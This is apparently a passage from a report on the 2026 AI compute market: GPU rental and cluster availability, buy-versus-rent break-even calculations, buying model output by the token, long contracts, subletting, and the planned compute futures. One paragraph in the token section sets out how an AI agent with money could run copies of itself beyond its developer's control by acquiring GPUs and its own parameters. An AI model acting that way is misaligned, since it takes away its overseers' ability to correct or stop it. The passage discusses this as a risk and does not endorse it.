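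The H200s that SpaceX is offering are the only visible alternative. They have the same processor as the H100, so all 50,000 would finish the run in about 59 days. At $5 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $350 million instead of $200 million. The buyer would have to persuade SpaceX to rent out the whole cluster for two months, and the network would have to let all 50,000 GPUs work together. If another tenant takes the H200s, a buyer with $350 million has no obvious alternative that doesn't require a long contract.

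### Where more money stops helping

The time to finish a run includes the wait for the GPUs:

days to finish = days waiting + GPU-hours ÷ (24 × number of GPUs)

A larger cluster finishes a run faster but usually takes longer to find. The $2 million run takes 57 days on 512 GPUs and 29 days on 1,024, so the larger cluster gives an earlier finish only if finding it takes less than four extra weeks. In mid-2024 it probably took less than that. In December 2026, with 1,024 GPUs in short supply, a buyer who can get 512 immediately would probably do better to start with those.

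Going from 1,024 GPUs to 4,096 would save at most another three weeks. Paying a premium for the larger cluster makes sense for this run only if the premium also brings the GPUs sooner, and Baker's account suggests it often doesn't.

The buyer would finish the $200 million run sooner by waiting for a large cluster than by starting now on a small one. On 4,096 GPUs the run would take almost two years, and the model would be out of date by the end. Waiting six months for 32,768 GPUs and then training for three months would finish it more than a year earlier. A buyer with twice the budget could outbid other customers for a cluster that is about to become free. If no cluster is about to become free, the extra money can only help pay for a new one, which would take months.

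## Renting compared with buying chips, buying model output and signing long contracts

Short rental is the most liquid way to turn money into computing power for anyone who needs direct control of up to a few hundred GPUs. Buyers who only need work done by an existing model can get it faster and with less commitment by paying an AI company for the model's output. Getting thousands of GPUs on one network usually requires a contract for a year or more.

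| Route | Speed | Depth | Exit | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rental (under three months) | Minutes to weeks | Good up to a few hundred GPUs | Easy on-demand, rarely a refund on reservations | Payment card or credit, quotas, some identity checks |
| Buying GPUs | Weeks for a node, months for a cluster | Large, for buyers with space and power | Resale at an uncertain price | No quota, but export controls apply |
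| Buying model output | Minutes | Large, up to the seller's rate limit | Stop at any time | Seller's usage rules and country bans |
| Contract rental | Weeks to months | Up to tens of thousands of GPUs | Subletting, if the contract allows it | Proof of funding, advance payment |
| Compute futures | Not yet trading | Delivers no GPUs | Not yet trading | Not yet trading |

### Buying GPUs

Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its data-centre GPUs, so most buyers have to ask server makers for a quote. Patel and Nishball's 2024 estimate for a large cluster comes to about $35,000 per H100, including its share of the server and network. Cheah put an installed H100 at $50,000 or more the same year. Server makers raised their prices in early 2026, so the higher figure is now the safer guide for a small buyer.

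中财网 reports that a provider recovers the cost of a B200 in about nine months. At early December's rent of $8.92 an hour, a B200 rented out for nine months with no idle time would bring in about $59,000, which is a rough estimate of its current price.

A dealer with a server in stock can ship it within days, but the buyer also needs somewhere to put it. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes, and few offices have the wiring or cooling for that. So most small owners rent space in a data centre, where eight servers need more than 80 kilowatts and a thousand GPUs need over a megawatt. A buyer who has to build a site may wait years for a grid connection.

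Companies that own their GPUs aren't limited by a cloud company's quota, and no cloud company can take the machines back. But a Chinese company needs a US licence to buy even one H100.

### When owning an H100 becomes cheaper

Suppose that an H100 costs $50,000 installed and that the alternative is to rent one at $2.95 an hour, the late November 2026 price. The owner also has running costs. Space in a data centre might cost $200 a month per kilowatt, or $260 for the 1.3 kilowatts that one GPU and its share of the server need. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and an allowance for repairs and staff, the total is about $0.60 an hour. A month has 730 hours, so

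months to break even = purchase price ÷ [730 × (rent × share of hours used − running cost)]

A buyer who uses the GPU all the time saves $2.35 an hour by owning it and recovers the $50,000 in 29 months. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption changed | Months to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Purchase price of $35,000 | 20 |
| Rent of $3.53 (median advertised rate, mid-October 2026) | 23 |
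| Rent of $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | 62 |
| Rent falls steadily by half over five years | 36 |
| Buyer needs the GPU for half the hours | 78 |
| Owner sells the GPU for $25,000 at the end | 15 |

If the buyer could have earned 10% a year on the money elsewhere, the first result rises to about 33 months.

A company with less than a year of steady work is better off renting under nearly any of these assumptions. For two years of work, the better choice depends mostly on the purchase price and the resale value. Someone who buys an H100 in December 2026 and keeps it would break even in spring 2029, six years after the chip first reached customers. Some renters have signed H100 contracts through 2028, so buying on that basis isn't unreasonable, but it leaves little room for rents to fall.

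How much of the time the GPU is needed matters even more. A renter who needs a GPU for half the hours can stop paying for the other half, while an owner keeps paying for the space. The owner could offer the spare hours on a marketplace such as Vast.ai. If all those hours were rented at $2 an hour after the marketplace's cut, the break-even time would drop from 78 months to 37.

The same calculation favours buying a B200. If the chip costs $59,000, rents for $8.92 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, the owner breaks even after about ten months of use. But the buyer first has to get it delivered and installed, and rents have to stay high until the buyer breaks even. H100 buyers made the same bet in 2023, and many of their machines arrived just as rents fell.

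Resale value carries the same risk, because a used GPU is worth what it can still earn. An H100 with three years of life left, no idle time, and a rent that halves over those years would earn about $42,000 after running costs if the rent started at $2.95 an hour. If it started at $1.70, the H100 would earn about $18,000. A buyer would pay less than this in each case, to allow for interest and idle time. An owner who wants to sell because rents have collapsed will therefore get much less for the GPU.

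### Buying model output by the token

AI companies sell the output of their models by the token, and a customer needs only an account, a means of payment and a short program. Customers can get their first answer within minutes of signing up. The seller finds the GPUs, keeps them running and shares them among many customers, so no customer pays for setup or idle hours.

SemiAnalysis was able to buy billions of tokens of model output in a week during the spring 2026 GPU shortage. It wrote in April that its staff had used that much in the previous seven days, at an average of about $5 per million tokens. At that price, two billion tokens cost about $10,000.

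Tokens are an expensive way to buy raw computation. At $5 per million, $1 million buys 200 billion tokens. Leading AI companies don't publish the size of their models, but if a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, generating those tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 operations. The same money buys more than ten times as many operations in rented H100 time. Token buyers are also paying to use a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

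Renting a GPU is easier to compare with buying tokens when the model is open, since anyone can run it. Suppose a B200 rented at $8.92 an hour can produce 10 million tokens an hour, and a seller charges $2 per million for the same model's output. Renting is then cheaper only for a customer who averages more than about 4.5 million tokens an hour, day and night, which is 45% of what the GPU can produce. A customer with bursts of demand would seldom reach that average. Token prices fell in 2026 while B200 rents rose, which made renting less attractive for this kind of work.

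#### Rate limits and usage rules

Sellers normally limit how many tokens an account can use per minute, and raise the limit as the customer builds up a payment history. With a limit of 2 million tokens a minute and a price of $5 per million, a customer can spend at most $14,400 a day. Large customers can negotiate a higher limit. They can also divide the work among several sellers. This is easier than dividing a training run among several GPU clouds, because most requests don't depend on one another.

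The seller also decides what customers may do with its models. Leading AI companies forbid uses such as writing malware, scan requests for signs of abuse and can close accounts, whereas a GPU provider rarely knows what its customers are running. Some AI companies are stricter about nationality than the law requires. Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese companies. Under the November 2026 export rule, such a company can still rent several hundred H100s abroad.

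#### What it can replace

Buying tokens can usually fully replace renting GPUs for programming, translation, customer service, reading documents and running AI agents, and it is a better option for anyone who can't manage a server. It only partly replaces renting for customers who want to adapt a model. Some sellers will train a model further on a customer's data, but they generally keep the result on their own machines.

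Buying model output can't replace renting for someone who wants to train a new model, run a private one or study a model's internal workings. It also doesn't suit a customer who isn't allowed to send data to the seller, or who wants to do something the seller forbids.

The difference also matters for the concern that an AI agent with money could run more copies of itself. An agent could buy more output from the model it is based on, but the developer would process every request and could cut the agent off. To run copies outside the developer's control, the agent would need both GPUs and the model's parameters.

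### Contract rental

According to SemiAnalysis, contracts of three months or more make up most of the rental market by value, and their length varies with the type of customer. One-year contracts serve companies that aren't AI developers, along with large buyers who need extra capacity. AI start-ups and smaller developers mostly sign for one to three years. The largest developers sign for four or five years, most often five.

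Some long contracts now involve prepayments above 20%. A cluster of 1,024 H100s at March's one-year rate of $2.35 an hour would cost $63 million over three years. With a 20% prepayment, the customer would pay $12.6 million before running anything.

In January 2026, renting an H100 cost about $1.78 an hour on a one-year contract and $2.60 on demand, so the contract was cheaper for a customer who would use the GPUs for more than about eight months of the year. The saving is worth less to a start-up that doesn't know what it will need in six months.

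Long contracts are nearly the only way to get the largest clusters. The biggest AI developers often reserve a cluster before the provider has built it, which lets them influence its storage, network and other hardware, while short-term renters get whatever the provider has already built. These developers usually take bare machines and install their own software.

Long contracts also help providers finance new clusters. With a five-year contract, a provider can borrow for five years with little risk that its rental income will fall before it repays the loan. In a rising market, though, it would earn more from short contracts, because it could raise the rent sooner. SemiAnalysis expects most projects financed this way to earn the provider an annual percentage return in the teens.

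Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud and resells the compute to an AI developer. The neocloud can then borrow more cheaply, because its lenders rely on the hyperscaler's credit instead of the developer's. The hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue in return for taking the risk that the developer won't pay.

### Subletting in 2026

A customer who sublets GPUs to get out of a contract bears the loss if the subtenant stops paying, and has to separate the subtenant's machines from its own.

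Subletting could be profitable during the spring shortage, and SemiAnalysis compared renters who did it to people who let their apartments during the Monaco Grand Prix. A company that had signed a one-year contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 could have sublet its H100s in March at about $2.35, the new one-year rate. On 64 GPUs, the difference comes to about $30,000 a month.

After multi-year rents fell in November, customers who sublet could lose money. A start-up that owes $10 million on its contract and sublets at 30% below its own rate recovers at most $7 million, and loses more for every week the machines sit idle. Subletting works best as a way out of a contract when GPUs are scarce, but that is also when the fewest customers want to give them up.

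### Compute futures

A futures contract lets two parties fix a price now for a later date. CME Group, which runs several large American futures exchanges, and its rival Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) both announced GPU futures in May 2026. CME would base its contracts on Silicon Data's indexes, and ICE on Ornn's. Neither product appears to be trading as of early December.

CME had planned to launch its compute futures on 5 October, subject to review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. In August the CFTC asked for public comments on such contracts. It saw possible benefits for managing risk but was concerned about opaque prices and a concentrated market, according to Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). The CFTC then extended its review of CME's contracts to 9 November, citing "novel or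 complex issues", according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026).

On 4 November CME agreed to wait at least another 60 days, so its AI compute futures can't start trading before 2027. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Financial Times* and The Information, adds that CME agreed on the condition that no other regulated exchange lists a similar contract in the meantime. ICE's futures were due later in 2026, but ICE had not named a date by August, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*.

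Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, asked why CME faced a long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product.

#### Why a future protects the budget but delivers no GPU

Each CME contract would cover 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month, and traders could buy contracts for months up to three years ahead. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) specifies financial settlement, which means traders exchange money, not GPU time, when a contract ends.

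Suppose a company plans to rent 64 H100s for a month next summer and buys 64 contracts at $3.00 per GPU-hour. The table shows what happens if both the index and the company's own rent end up at $4.00 or at $2.00.

| | Price rises to $4.00 | Price falls to $2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent paid to the provider | $186,880 | $93,440 |
| Gain or loss on the futures | Gain of $46,720 | Loss of $46,720 |
| Net cost | $140,160 | $140,160 |

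Either way, the company pays $3.00 an hour. CME's trading and settlement fees would come to about $440 for a company that isn't an exchange member, or 0.3% of the cost.

If every provider has sold out, a company that holds GPU futures still receives any gain on them, but it has no GPUs. A contract for oil or wheat can end in delivery because the seller can store the goods until the date arrives. A GPU-hour can't be stored, so a seller who promised one for next summer would have to keep a machine free. That promise is a reservation, which Amazon and Google already sell for shorter periods.

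Futures can also fail to cover the full rise in a company's rent. CME's contracts would track on-demand rents at neoclouds but not at hyperscalers, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. If the index rises by 50 cents while the company's provider raises its rate by $1, the futures cover only half the increase. On-demand prices can also stay level after providers run out of machines, as they did in early 2026. A buyer forced to move from a sold-out neocloud at $3 to Amazon at $6 might then receive nothing from the futures.

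#### Who would gain, and whether the indexes are good enough

GPU owners and their lenders lose money when rents fall, and renters pay more when rents rise, so each side could use futures to pass its risk to the other. Lenders could also use futures prices to value the GPUs that secure their loans.

This could eventually help people who want to rent for a few weeks. A provider now needs a long contract largely to persuade a lender that the rent will keep coming in. If it could fix the price of its GPU-hours for three years on an exchange, it might be able to borrow against machines that it rents out by the day. The price contract wouldn't cover the risk that the machines stand idle.

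All of this depends on an index that traders can't easily move. Andrawes Bahou, the chief executive of Compute Desk, told the CFTC that someone would probably manipulate indexes that use on-demand and short-term deals, because such deals are few and cheap to influence. Compute Desk sells competing price data, but 金融界 cites a similar warning from Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand.

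A trader holding 10,000 of CME's contracts would have an incentive to push up the index, because a 10-cent rise would earn them $730,000. Renting 64 H100s for a week at 50% above a market rate of $2.95 an hour would cost only about $16,000 extra. Whether that would raise the index by 10 cents depends on how many other prices the index includes and how it treats outliers. CME's planned index draws mainly on advertised prices, which a provider can change without renting out any GPUs.
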